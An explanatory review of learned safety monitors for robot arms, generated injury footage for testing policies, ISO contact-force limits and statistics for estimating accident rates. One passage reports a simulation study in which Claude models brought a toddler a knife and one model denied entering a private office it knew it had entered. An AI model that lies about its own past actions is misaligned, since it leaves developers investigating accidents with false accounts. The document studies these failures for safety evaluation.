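### How many hazards it detects

Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on 1,352 examples that no detector had seen in training, including 613 hazards. Its balanced accuracy was 92.1%, averaged over three training runs. The version they selected caught 92.5% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of the safe examples, or about 46 misses and 60 false alarms.

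They also made a smaller benchmark of 300 questions, 100 of them involving hazards, to compare Safe-Guard with general-purpose models. For each question, the model gets the current views, the robot's state and a proposed action chunk, and must predict whether executing the chunk would cause a hazardous event.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on 300 questions |
|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the hazard data | 91.1% |
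| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on the hazard data | 86.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 73.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% |

The general-purpose models did well when the danger was explicit in the commands, but they mostly missed collisions when the commands were joint angles for two arms. This is unsurprising, since the position of an elbow has to be calculated from the angles. When a question involved a knife and a hand, the models' judgments depended too much on the presence of the knife and too little on where the hand was, so a monitor with the same flaw would stop a robot from chopping carrots even when nobody was nearby.

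The comparison reflects training data more than the models' general ability. After training on the hazard data, Qwen3-VL-2B beat all the leading commercial models, which are far larger. The best general-purpose model also rose to 81.0% when it received richer inputs and one example of each category. *Guardian* (2025) similarly found that an off-the-shelf vision-language model distinguished task success from failure so poorly that using it as a checker made the robot worse at tasks it would otherwise have completed.

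### Letting the monitor interrupt the robot

A monitor that scores well on stored examples can still be of little help to a moving robot, because each retreat changes what happens next. Shan and colleagues therefore tested the whole system on four simulated tasks from Safe-Guard's training: ordering blocks by size, passing an object between two arms, hanging a mug and stacking two blocks.

Any monitor that interrupts often will prevent some accidents, because a retreating arm does less. To allow for this, the researchers made every competing monitor reject the same share of chunks as Safe-Guard, and included one that rejected chunks at random. The table combines the results from tidy scenes and scenes with randomised conditions, 160 trials in all.

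| Monitor | Trials with a hazard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 132 |
| Random rejection | 35 | 130 |
| ContactGuard-style | 21 | 135 |
| Safe-Guard without generated frames | 23 | 134 |
| Safe-Guard | 13 | 137 |
| Perfect detector | 5 | 140 |

Random interruptions prevented hardly anything, so Safe-Guard's benefit came from choosing the right chunks to reject. Safe-Guard also did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Even with the perfect detector, which rejects exactly the hazardous chunks, five trials still went wrong, perhaps because retreating cannot always prevent a hazard that is only a second away.

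In a larger run of 400 paired trials, Safe-Guard cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. Replaying every chunk the policy had proposed showed that Safe-Guard had rejected 82.0% of the hazardous ones and roughly 5% of the safe ones. Its recall on the new stored examples was ten percentage points higher, though with more false alarms. Part of the gap may arise because a policy's own mistakes don't necessarily resemble good movements that a program has altered.

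For the physical test, the group first adapted Safe-Guard with 258 examples that people had checked. They then staged three hazardous scenarios with a single UR7e robot arm, using 20 layouts of each. Two observers counted the hazards from video without knowing which monitor was running. Hazards occurred in 43 of the 60 runs with no monitor, 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera, and six with Safe-Guard.

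This is strong evidence that the monitor works on a real arm in scenes like these. The scenes were designed to cause accidents, so the drop from 43 to six doesn't show how often a robot would cause accidents in ordinary work. Safe-Guard raised three false alarms in 60 runs with no obstacle. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. On five ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 74.0% of runs with the monitor and 75.5% without it, a difference of three runs in 200.

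### Why geometry catches collisions and misses drops

Robots have long had a simpler safeguard against collisions, which uses no learned model. From the commanded joint angles, a program computes where every part of the arm will be, a calculation called forward kinematics. With $q_t$ as the joint angles at step $t$, $B_k(q_t)$ as the space that part $k$ of the robot then occupies, and $O_j$ as the space occupied by obstacle $j$, the smallest gap along the movement is

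$$d = \min_{t,\,k,\,j}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(B_k(q_t),\, O_j\big)$$

The program rejects the movement if $d$ falls below a chosen margin. The obstacles can include the other arm and the table.

Shan and colleagues ran a geometric check of this kind on the same 400 trials, giving it exact information about the simulated scene and adding limits for the joints and the table. The policy alone caused a contact in 52 trials and a loss of support in 56. The geometric check reduced contacts to 11 but losses of support only to 49, while Safe-Guard reduced losses of support to 25.

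The gap $d$ depends only on shapes and positions, while a drop depends on forces. Suppose two fingers hold a mug of mass $m$, each pressing with force $N$, and the friction coefficient is $\mu$. If the arm accelerates upwards at $a$, the mug stays in the grip only if

$$2\mu N \ge m(g + a)$$

In an invented example, a robot arm grips a 300-gram mug between two fingers, each pressing with 4 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Holding the mug still takes about 2.9 newtons per finger, so a slow lift works. Accelerating it upwards at 5 metres per second squared takes about 4.4 newtons per finger, so the mug slips. The arm can follow the same collision-free path in both cases, so the geometric check gives the same result. A 450-gram mug would slip even if the arm held it still.

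Generated video can help here because it shows an outcome. Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different kinds of frames and compared the versions on a separate set of examples. Adding a video of the proposed chunk raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 points over the current views alone. The gain was 7.9 points for losses of support and 2.6 for contact. The commands already imply most contacts because they specify where the arm will go, but a slipping mug is visible only in the outcome.

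The video has to show the chunk under review to help much. The gain was only 1.1 points when the researchers used a video of what the policy itself would have done, which might be quite different. In another test, they left Safe-Guard unchanged and swapped in generated frames from an unrelated example, and balanced accuracy on the 300 questions fell by 10.9 points. Swapping the commands lowered it by 36.8 points, so Safe-Guard relies mostly on the commands and uses the video as a supplement.

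The closed-loop results fit this. In the run of 400 trials, a version without generated frames cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 16.8%. That was nearly two thirds of the full improvement, and the generated frames accounted for the rest. A developer could reasonably decide that video isn't worth the computation for a robot that mainly has to avoid hitting things, but it is easier to justify for a robot that carries crockery.

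Even with video, 25 of the 56 trials with a loss of support remained. Some of those drops probably depend on friction or grip force, which the cameras do not show. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that adjusting a model's probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable.

The geometric check may still be the better defence against collisions. For the policy alone, the contacts and losses of support add up to the total of 108 hazardous trials. If they also add up to the total with Safe-Guard, 18 of its trials still had a contact, compared with 11 for the geometric check. A robot could run both and retreat when either raises an alarm, but it would then have the false alarms of both. In these trials the geometric check was given the exact shape and position of everything, which real robots don't have. On the real arm, where it had to rely on a depth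 camera, it did much worse than Safe-Guard.

Distance alone is also a poor measure of danger to people. Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that keeping a person safe may require limits on distance, speed and contact force together. A knife lying still five centimetres from a hand can be less dangerous than one swinging towards it from thirty centimetres away.

### ContactGuard and the case for a separate model

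*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need a policy capable of generating video. Its own world model predicts latent states without turning them into images. The researchers trained that model on unlabelled recordings of their robot, some from a policy and some from people steering the arms. Only the final part, a simple classifier that converts a predicted latent state into a probability of failure, needed labels, and about 250 labelled grasps per task were enough.

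ContactGuard waits until the policy's next commands include closing the gripper. Half a second before the fingers close, the world model predicts the state one second ahead, which is half a second after the grasp. If the predicted state looks like a failed grasp, the robot stops with the gripper still open. The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds.

When a monitor stops a robot, researchers normally can't tell whether the monitor was right, because they don't see what would have happened. To find out, Zheng and colleagues had the robot pause for five seconds with the gripper open whenever ContactGuard would have aborted, then continue with the original commands so that they could record the result. They ran 50 live trials for each of four objects. The last two columns in the table give the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success,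 where guessing would give 0.5.

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps aborted | Using the current view | Using the predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

In total, ContactGuard caught 82 of 94 failures and stopped 13 of 106 good grasps. It clearly did better with predictions than with only the current view, but that is a weak baseline because the current view leaves out what the robot is about to do. A simple classifier given the current view and the planned commands, but no prediction, scored 0.96 on the box and 0.90 on the towel, almost as well as the full system. Prediction made a larger difference for the cup and the pencil.

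The labels record failed grasps, not damage. ContactGuard also does not cover what happens after the grasp, when an arm may carry the cup into a shelf or drop it.

Shan and colleagues built their own version of this design, trained it on their hazard data and tuned it as much as Safe-Guard. It reached 87.9% on the new examples, against 92.1% for Safe-Guard. Another comparison suggests that using the policy's own video model explains only part of this gap. When they replaced the policy's video part with a separately trained world model of the same architecture, balanced accuracy fell by 2.1 points, from 89.7% to 87.6%. Reducing each camera view to a single list of numbers, which is close to what ContactGuard does, lowered the score by 8.2 points on the 300 questions. A separate model that kept track of where things are in the picture might therefore do nearly as well as Safe-Guard. On the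 real arm, 11 runs were still hazardous with the ContactGuard-style monitor and six with Safe-Guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

A separate world model may well be worth slightly lower accuracy. Suppose the part of the policy that generates video fails to represent a glass behind a cereal box. The policy may then plan a movement through the glass, and the generated video will show the arm passing through empty space. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one failure of sensing or modelling can defeat several safeguards at once. Safe-Guard has some protection because it also receives the current camera views directly. A separate world model would add more protection, though two models that use the same cameras can still both miss the glass.

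Another way to catch such errors is to compare the prediction with what the cameras record during the movement, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *When to Trust Imagination*. If a box hides a glass from the cameras, though, the error might go unnoticed until the glass breaks.

### Labels from whole runs

Recording contacts and falls takes a simulator or careful staging, so it is tempting to use a cheaper label. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained a similar monitor using only the result of each run. For a run of $T$ frames, the risk that the monitor should predict at frame $t$ is

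$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run succeeded} \\ t/(T-1) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

The risk rises steadily to 1 by the end of a failed run, regardless of when the mistake happened, so nobody has to find that moment. The monitor still worked reasonably well. On a real robot, its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes.

The experiments confirm that a monitor needs the proposed actions as input. In simulation, the part of the system that predicts ahead had a balanced accuracy of 76% with the real actions, 67% when the researchers substituted actions from another run of the same task, and 60% when they retrained it with no actions.

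However, the label can be badly wrong for damage. If a robot breaks a glass and then finishes stacking the plates, every frame of that run is labelled as zero risk, including the one in which the glass breaks. If it breaks the glass a fifth of the way through a run that fails, the label is only 0.2 at that moment and rises to 1 at the end, when the arm may be standing still. A monitor trained this way can learn to recognise a task that is going badly, but a developer who wants to prevent breakage needs labels for the breakages themselves.

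### Accidents that nobody thought to cause

One objection to causing accidents on purpose for training data is that the monitor learns only the kinds of accident its makers thought of, because they chose which movements to alter and which events the rules would count. Other kinds also happen in real use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, raises a similar doubt. It describes a monitor with separate detectors for erratic movement and for lack of progress, and acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure.

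The results on unfamiliar tasks partly support the objection. On four tasks absent from its training, Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy fell from 92.1% to 75.9%. Since guessing gives 50%, it lost nearly two fifths of its advantage over chance. In closed-loop trials on four unseen tasks, it cut the share of trials with a hazard from 29.8% to 17.3%, a reduction of 42%, compared with 60% on familiar tasks. So the monitor had learned something more general than a list of particular accidents, but it would protect a robot that met new tasks every day much less than one that did familiar tasks.

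A competing guard was less effective on independently generated hazards than on its developers' own. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rearranged simulated objects so that a normally safe action became hazardous, and trained a vision-language model to block such actions. With the guard running, five policies triggered the hazard in about 7% of scenes on average, and in 8% when the scenes came from templates left out of training. On independently generated hazards, the guard reduced the rate from 84.2% to 24.2%, which is still about three times the rate on the held-out templates.

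A monitor trained only on successful runs needs no list of accidents, because it treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous. Shan and colleagues tested one, modelled on an existing method called FAIL-Detect, and it caught just 39% of the hazards in the new examples. On unseen tasks its balanced accuracy was 56.7%, barely better than guessing. Training on an incomplete set of accidents worked better. *SAFE* (2025) explains that unfamiliarity is a poor sign of danger because a general-purpose robot often meets tasks it has never seen, and most of them are harmless.

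General-purpose models might be a more promising answer, since their makers did not train them on a particular list of robot accidents. They scored up to 73.0% on the 300 questions, or 81.0% with more help, while Safe-Guard scored 75.9% on unseen tasks. The questions differ, so these figures do not show which is better, but they suggest that Safe-Guard's large lead may shrink or disappear outside its training tasks. Testing the general-purpose models on the unseen tasks would have been the fairest comparison, but Shan and colleagues did not do this.

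New tasks also test only part of the objection, because the same kind of event rules decide what counts as a hazard. If no rule covers an egg crushed in the gripper, a chunk that crushes one is labelled safe in both training and testing, and the monitor is scored as correct for allowing it. In a better test, one group would build the monitor and another would stage the accidents without telling the first group what it planned to break.

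## Injury to people: generated footage of events that cannot be staged

Researchers can stage a broken plate or a coffee spill, but they cannot deliberately injure a volunteer, so Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated the footage for *RoboShackles*. Their dataset has 7,200 clips in which a robot arm hurts somebody or creates a household hazard, and 6,000 ordinary robot recordings for comparison. They used it to test whether policies hold still in dangerous scenes, and to train one policy to do so.

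### How an ordinary recording becomes a stabbing

The clips start from DROID, the collection of robot recordings used to train Ctrl-World. Yin and colleagues kept about 90,000 recordings that show the arm clearly from the outside and took the first frame of each. The process is then automatic until the final review.

1. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, describes the original scene and writes an instruction for changing the first frame.
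2. Qwen-Image, an image editor, makes the change.
3. Qwen3-VL looks at the edited picture and describes the accident that should follow.
4. Wan2.7, a video generator available through Alibaba's cloud service, turns the picture and the description into a video in a single attempt.

Two categories cover direct harm, one with only a human hand in view and one with a whole person. If the robot in the original recording puts a mug on a plate, the editor might replace the mug with a knife and the plate with an open hand. The description in step 3 may involve the robot throwing, smashing, stabbing or grasping, and has to include the injury and bleeding.

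Four more categories cover indirect harm, where the instruction can sound harmless:

- **Fire:** the robot turns on a gas stove under a pot filled nearly to the brim with oil.
- **Electricity:** it puts a plugged-in appliance into a sink full of water.
- **Water:** it opens a tap over a sink that is already full.
- **Falling objects:** it pushes something towards the edge of a table or shelf.

Most of these events hurt people only if something else happens afterward. For example, an overflowing sink causes an injury only if someone slips on the wet floor.

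Unlike a world model, Wan2.7 is given the outcome as part of its input and never receives the arm's commands. A clip of a blade cutting a hand is therefore not evidence that the movement shown would have cut it, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating the clips as physically validated. They do not state whether Wan2.7 was trained on footage of injuries.

### Objects from nowhere and hands that move

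Human reviewers checked all the generated clips and discarded those with severe visual errors, implausible motion or a mismatch with the description. In both direct-harm categories, the remaining clips have perfect scores for physical plausibility and for following the description. These scores are weak evidence that Wan2.7 generates accidents correctly, because the reviewers had already removed clips that failed on the same points. Yin and colleagues do not report how many clips the reviewers discarded, which would have helped estimate how often Wan2.7 gets an accident wrong.

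Examples of the defects include objects appearing suddenly, arms floating or passing through things, and the robot using another tool instead of the knife. In one clip, the human hand moves towards the target while the robot fails to act. In another, the robot never carries out the harmful action against the person.

These defects would distort a safety test. A knife that appears from nowhere could cause a false alarm. If the hand moves instead of the robot, a judge who looks only for contact between blade and skin would blame the policy for an accident it did not cause. If the video leaves out an attack, the test would miss it, and this error is probably the hardest of the three to notice.

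The missing attacks must be due at least partly to a general difficulty with making an arm carry out a described action, because the generator also failed to show the robot opening a tap, turning a gas knob and picking up a microwave oven. A violence filter on the training data might help explain the missing attacks, but it would not remove footage of those other actions. A world model trained on robot commands would probably place the arm more accurately, but it would also have to predict the injury without a description of it.

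Reviewers can reject a generated video in which a knife floats, but they have no real recording of the same stabbing for comparison, so they cannot tell whether a blade moving as shown would scratch the skin or cut to the bone.

### A test that counts every movement

Yin and colleagues tested thirteen policies on 1,200 scenes, 200 from each category, with instructions in Chinese, English, Japanese and Swahili. The policies did not see the generated videos. Each received an instruction and the edited first frame, with any other camera views masked, and returned an action chunk that nobody ran on a robot or in a simulator. With $a_{t,i}$ as the $i$-th number in the command for step $t$, the chunk counted as safe only if

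$$\max_{t,\; i \le 6} |a_{t,i}| < 0.01$$

Ten of the policies failed this test in every scene. Of the other three, OpenVLA failed in 95.67% of scenes, WoG in 98.92% and Moto in 99.92%.

The policies almost never hold still, which is a fair criticism of robots that may receive malicious instructions. But this does not show that they would have hurt anyone, because an arm that backs away from the hand or puts the knife down also moves enough to exceed the threshold and count as unsafe. The group did not report the same measurement for harmless scenes. The policies would probably score close to 100% there too, because they learn from recordings in which the robot nearly always does something.

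The threshold also means different things for different policies, whose commands contain seven, eight or 26 numbers per step. If the numbers are changes in position in metres, 0.01 is a centimetre. If they are target joint angles, they are far from zero even when the arm is still. The test can also count a dangerous action as safe, because it ignores the last number in a typical seven-number command, which controls the gripper. A policy could pass by keeping the arm still while opening the gripper and dropping the knife on the hand.

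The generated videos matter in the second experiment, in which the group retrained WoG. This policy predicts a compressed description of the future to help it choose its commands. For the 6,000 hazardous training clips, the correct command was to do nothing. For the 6,000 ordinary recordings, it was whatever the robot had originally done. With $c$ as the compressed description of the generated accident and $f$ as the policy's own prediction, each hazardous clip also added a penalty:

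$$\max(0,\ \cos(c, f) - 0.2)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the two are alike, so the policy learns to predict futures unlike the accident. This makes sense for a robot that will hold still, since the accident then doesn't happen. A model for safety testing would have to predict futures like the accident.

After retraining, the WoG policy moved in only 9.67% of the hazardous scenes. The rate was lowest for scenes with a hand (0.5%) and highest for falling objects (18.0%). On ordinary tasks in simulation, the policy's success rate fell from 92.7% to 74.7% for picking up a Coke can but rose for opening and closing drawers.

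The policy may not have learned to recognise danger. The hazardous training clips all started from edited pictures, while the safe recordings were unedited, and the same editing process produced the test scenes. A policy could do well by holding still whenever it detects traces of the image editor, or whenever the instruction mentions a threat. The group could check this by editing harmless objects, such as a spoon and a bowl, into the pictures and seeing whether the policy still moves, but they report no such check.

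### How hard a robot may touch a person

The safety standards' limits on force and pressure for each part of the body first appeared in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO, the international standards body, has since added the specification's content to ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025).

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits largely to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers measured when slowly applied pressure began to hurt at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The limits therefore mark the start of pain, well before serious injury. For contact that lasts less than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice as high. In the collision tests in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), for instance,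 the limit was 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a pressure limit allows less force from a sharp object than from a blunt one. If the limit were 200 newtons per square centimetre, a flat fingertip of one square centimetre could press with 200 newtons, but an edge with a hundredth of that area could press with only 2. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges, while force limits are usually the deciding factor for broad contact.

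A robot has to slow down before it touches anyone, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the person's soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed and both masses move at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed part of the robot's energy of motion, and setting that energy equal to the most the tissue can take without pain gives

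$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the tissue, $m_R$ the mass of the robot that takes part in the collision and $m_H$ that of the body part.

ISO/TS 15066 lists the mass of a forearm, $m_H$, as 2 kilograms. With a robot mass of 6 kilograms, a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 280 newtons, the robot may hit the forearm at up to 1.14 metres per second. A forearm trapped against a table can't recoil, which has the same effect as a very large $m_H$ and lowers the limit to 0.57 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't adjust the masses for a trapped limb, and recommend that engineers do so.

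A generated video can show which part of the body the robot touches and perhaps whether that part is trapped. It does not show force or pressure, which a camera does not record. But a tester who runs a policy in a world model also knows the commands and the robot's mass, and could put them into the formula. The video would then only have to show correctly where and when contact occurs. This method could have given a rough estimate of the force when the gripper touched a hand in Google DeepMind's simulator. It would not work for the *RoboShackles* clips, which have no associated commands, or for knife wounds, because the formula's spring model does not describe cut skin.

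The limits are also a poor fit for homes. ISO excludes household products from the standard, along with places open to the public or non-working adults. A force that starts to hurt a healthy adult could be much too high for a small child.

Experiments on people can provide data only up to about the point where injury begins. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested volunteers up to the most pain they could bear, and very few of them had even minor bruises. The clinical trial of impacts in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* covered only two places on the body and two contact surfaces because time and money were limited.

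To test more serious injuries, a laboratory needs a stand-in for the person. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes tests on real arms that included stabbing a baby doll. An ordinary doll shows only what the robot did, but a dummy with force sensors under its skin would also measure how hard the robot pressed. Researchers could then compare those readings with the contact that a world model had predicted from the same commands.

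### A knife for a toddler

Researchers can also use a simulator to count harmful acts without anyone judging an injury. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had five of Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the same situations in text, but in the simulation Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

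Bhamidipaty and colleagues explain that the models often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often such failures would happen in a home. The result is still good evidence that a model can give safe answers in text but act dangerously when controlling a robot.

The test also found that, in 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. Nobody gets hurt in that scenario, but a developer who asks a robot what happened before an accident could get a false answer.

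A simulator tracks objects, so it can determine whether the knife reached the toddler. The *RoboShackles* criterion would count a robot's movement as unsafe even if the robot was correctly moving the knife out of the child's reach. A learned world model could replace the simulator in such a test only if it preserved the knife's identity throughout the clip, and Wan2.7 sometimes changes an object's identity partway through. The simulation result does not show how many toddlers would have cut themselves, but a developer hardly needs that number to decide that the robot should not be near children.

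## From imagined accidents to an accident rate

Some safety decisions depend on how often an accident happens. A company that wants to put 10,000 robots in kitchens needs to know whether each one will break a glass every week or every ten years, but a generated video of a breaking glass doesn't show how often that will happen.

### Counting on real hardware

The direct method is to run the robot many times and count the accidents. If each trial has the same probability $p$ of an accident, the chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

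$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about $3/n$, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one accident happens along the way, it takes about 4,750.

At five minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. A laboratory could manage that once, but it would have to repeat the trials for each new version of the policy.

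Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 robot trials involve a wine glass, the limit for wine glasses is 5%, not 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If inspectors notice only half of all cracked cups, the limit doubles.

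A tester could generate 3,000 clean videos much faster, but they would only limit the rate at which the world model generates accidents.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a tester counts hazards with an automatic detector that has the same error rates as Safe-Guard, the monitor trained on deliberately caused accidents. The detector catches 92.5% of hazardous action chunks and wrongly flags 8.1% of safe ones. The table shows what it would flag among 10,000 chunks.

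| Hazardous chunks | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,534 (45%, as in its test set) | 4,194 | 443 | 90% |
| 100 (1%) | 93 | 802 | 10% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 809 | 1% |

When 1% of chunks are hazardous, the detector flags about 8.9% of all chunks, and about one flag in ten is correct. At 0.1%, it flags about 8.2%, and one flag in ninety is correct. The detector is equally good in every row, but the number of safe chunks that could trigger a false alarm changes. Shan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which does not depend on how common hazards are. It is therefore suitable for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many alarms will be false in use.

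A hazard rate of 1% per chunk is plausible. In the paper's closed-loop trials, 27% of runs without a monitor had a hazard, which would correspond to about 1% of chunks if each run had 30. But if the detector's errors were independent, it would also flag at least one chunk in 92% of completely safe runs of that length.

### Correcting the count

If the tester knows how often the detector is wrong, simple algebra can correct the count. Let $q$ be the flagged share, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate. The flags consist of real hazards and false alarms:

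$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. With the exact values of $q$, $r$ and $f$ from the 1% example, the correction gives exactly 1%.

In practice, the tester has only estimates of these values. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% but the tester believes $f$ is 7.1% instead of 8.1%. The formula gives 1.3%, which is thirteen times too high. If the tester believes $f$ is 9.1%, it gives −1.1%. An error of one percentage point is ordinary here, since the 8.1% comes from 739 safe examples and has a standard error of one point. Errors in recall matter much less. Using 82.5% instead of 92.5% changes the answer only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

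Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. With $n$ test cases, $m_0$ labelled safe examples and $m_1$ labelled hazardous ones, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

Generating more videos reduces only the first term. When accidents are rare, $p^2$ makes the last term negligible, which leaves the middle term, from the false alarm rate. To estimate a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.025 points, a tester would need about 1.7 million labelled safe chunks, even with unlimited generated videos. The tester could get the same precision by counting the hazards in 16,000 randomly chosen real chunks.

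Better statistics can help, but the gains are small compared with a thirteenfold error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the estimates of $r$ and $f$ within ranges that are plausible given the labelled examples. On language-model evaluations, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% in a version that groups cases by the judge's confidence.

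The correction also assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same in the test as in the labelled examples. The share of hazards does not have to match, which helps because labelled sets contain far more accidents than ordinary use. But Safe-Guard's error rates changed on the policy's own chunks, where its recall was 82.0% and its false alarm rate was 5.3%. If 1% of those chunks were hazardous, Safe-Guard would flag 6.1% of all the chunks, and correcting that figure with the earlier error rates would give an estimated hazard rate of −2.4%.

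*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $r$ and $f$ are close together. The retrained model that marked nearly every household action sequence as a failure had a recall of 97.5% and a false alarm rate of 99.4%, so the formula would divide by −0.019.

### Mistakes by the judge

When the test consists of generated videos, someone also has to decide what each video shows. Dai and colleagues compared four vision-language models with human annotators on 269 videos from NoPeBench, their collision benchmark. In 44 of these videos, most annotators saw the camera go through an obstacle or the obstacle vanish. Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of these violations with 78% precision, meaning that 78% of the videos it flagged contained one. GPT-6 Astra found 81% with 92% precision. The two open models found fewer than 60%.

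Precision, like the share of correct flags in the table, depends on how common violations are. By these figures, Claude Opus 5.5 raised about 11 false alarms in 225 harmless videos (5%), and GPT-6 Astra raised about three (a little over 1%). If only 1% of the videos contained a violation, precision would fall to about 16% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 38% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the GPT-6 Astra estimate is based on only three false alarms, the true value could be anywhere from about 17% to 75%.

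For a test to count an accident correctly, the world model has to show it and the judge has to notice it. In the robot-arm tests by Seo and colleagues, ordinary videos showed 54% of the real failures. A judge that notices 81% of what the videos show would reduce this to about 44%. Even with their noise search, which raised the 54% to 94%, the combined figure would be about 76%. (The judge's 81% comes from a different kind of video, so this is only an illustration.)

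False alarms roughly add up, because the model can invent an accident and the judge can see one in a harmless video. With $w$ for the world model and $j$ for the judge, the combined recall $R$ and false alarm rate $F$ are

$$R = r_w r_j + (1-r_w) f_j, \qquad F = f_w r_j + (1-f_w) f_j$$

and subtracting gives

$$R - F = (r_w - f_w)(r_j - f_j)$$

The correction divides by this difference. If the difference is 0.7 for the model and 0.7 for the judge, it is 0.49 for the two together, so the correction roughly doubles any error in the flagged share.

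The formulas assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether the video shows an accident. The world model and judge together could do worse than the formulas predict, since a blurred impact is harder to notice than a clear one. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data can make different parts of a system fail together. A judge and a world model trained on similar web video, with injuries filtered out, might both do poorly on the same accidents.

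### Scenes of unknown frequency

Even a perfect model and a perfect judge would not give an accident rate if the tester chose the scenes for being dangerous. The overall rate is a weighted average,

$$p = \sum_s P(s)\, h(s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how often scene $s$ occurs in use and $h(s)$ is the chance of an accident in it. Red teaming looks for scenes with a high $h(s)$ and provides no information about $P(s)$. Suppose that a policy behaves unsafely in 20% of a set of edited scenes. If such scenes make up one job in 50, they cause an accident in one job in 250. If they make up one job in 10,000, they cause one in 50,000. The videos would be the same in both cases.

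Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that testers of driving software can sometimes get around this with importance sampling. They test dangerous scenes more often than those scenes occur, then weight each result by $P(s)/G(s)$, where $G(s)$ is how often the test used that scene. A tester who knows both can recover the overall rate, but nobody knows $P(s)$ for edited kitchen scenes. The noise search's results also aren't random draws with a known $G$, because each step depends on the previous step's score.

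A developer could measure part of $P(s)$ without waiting for an accident, by using cameras on robots already at work to count how often a hand is within reach of the gripper or something lies on an open laptop. But this would miss any kind of scene the developer hadn't thought to count.

### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Badithela and colleagues offer a way to use a simulator without trusting it. They draw scenes at random from those the robot should handle, simulate all of them, and run a random subset on the real robot too. With $S_i$ as the simulated score for scene $i$ and $Y_i$ as the real one, a simple version of their estimate is

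$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - S_i)$$

The first term averages the results from $N$ scenes run only in simulation. The second corrects that average using the mean difference between real and simulated results in $n$ paired scenes. If a policy scores 70% in the simulation-only scenes, and in the paired scenes it scores an average of 8 points lower on the real robot than in simulation, the estimate is 62%.

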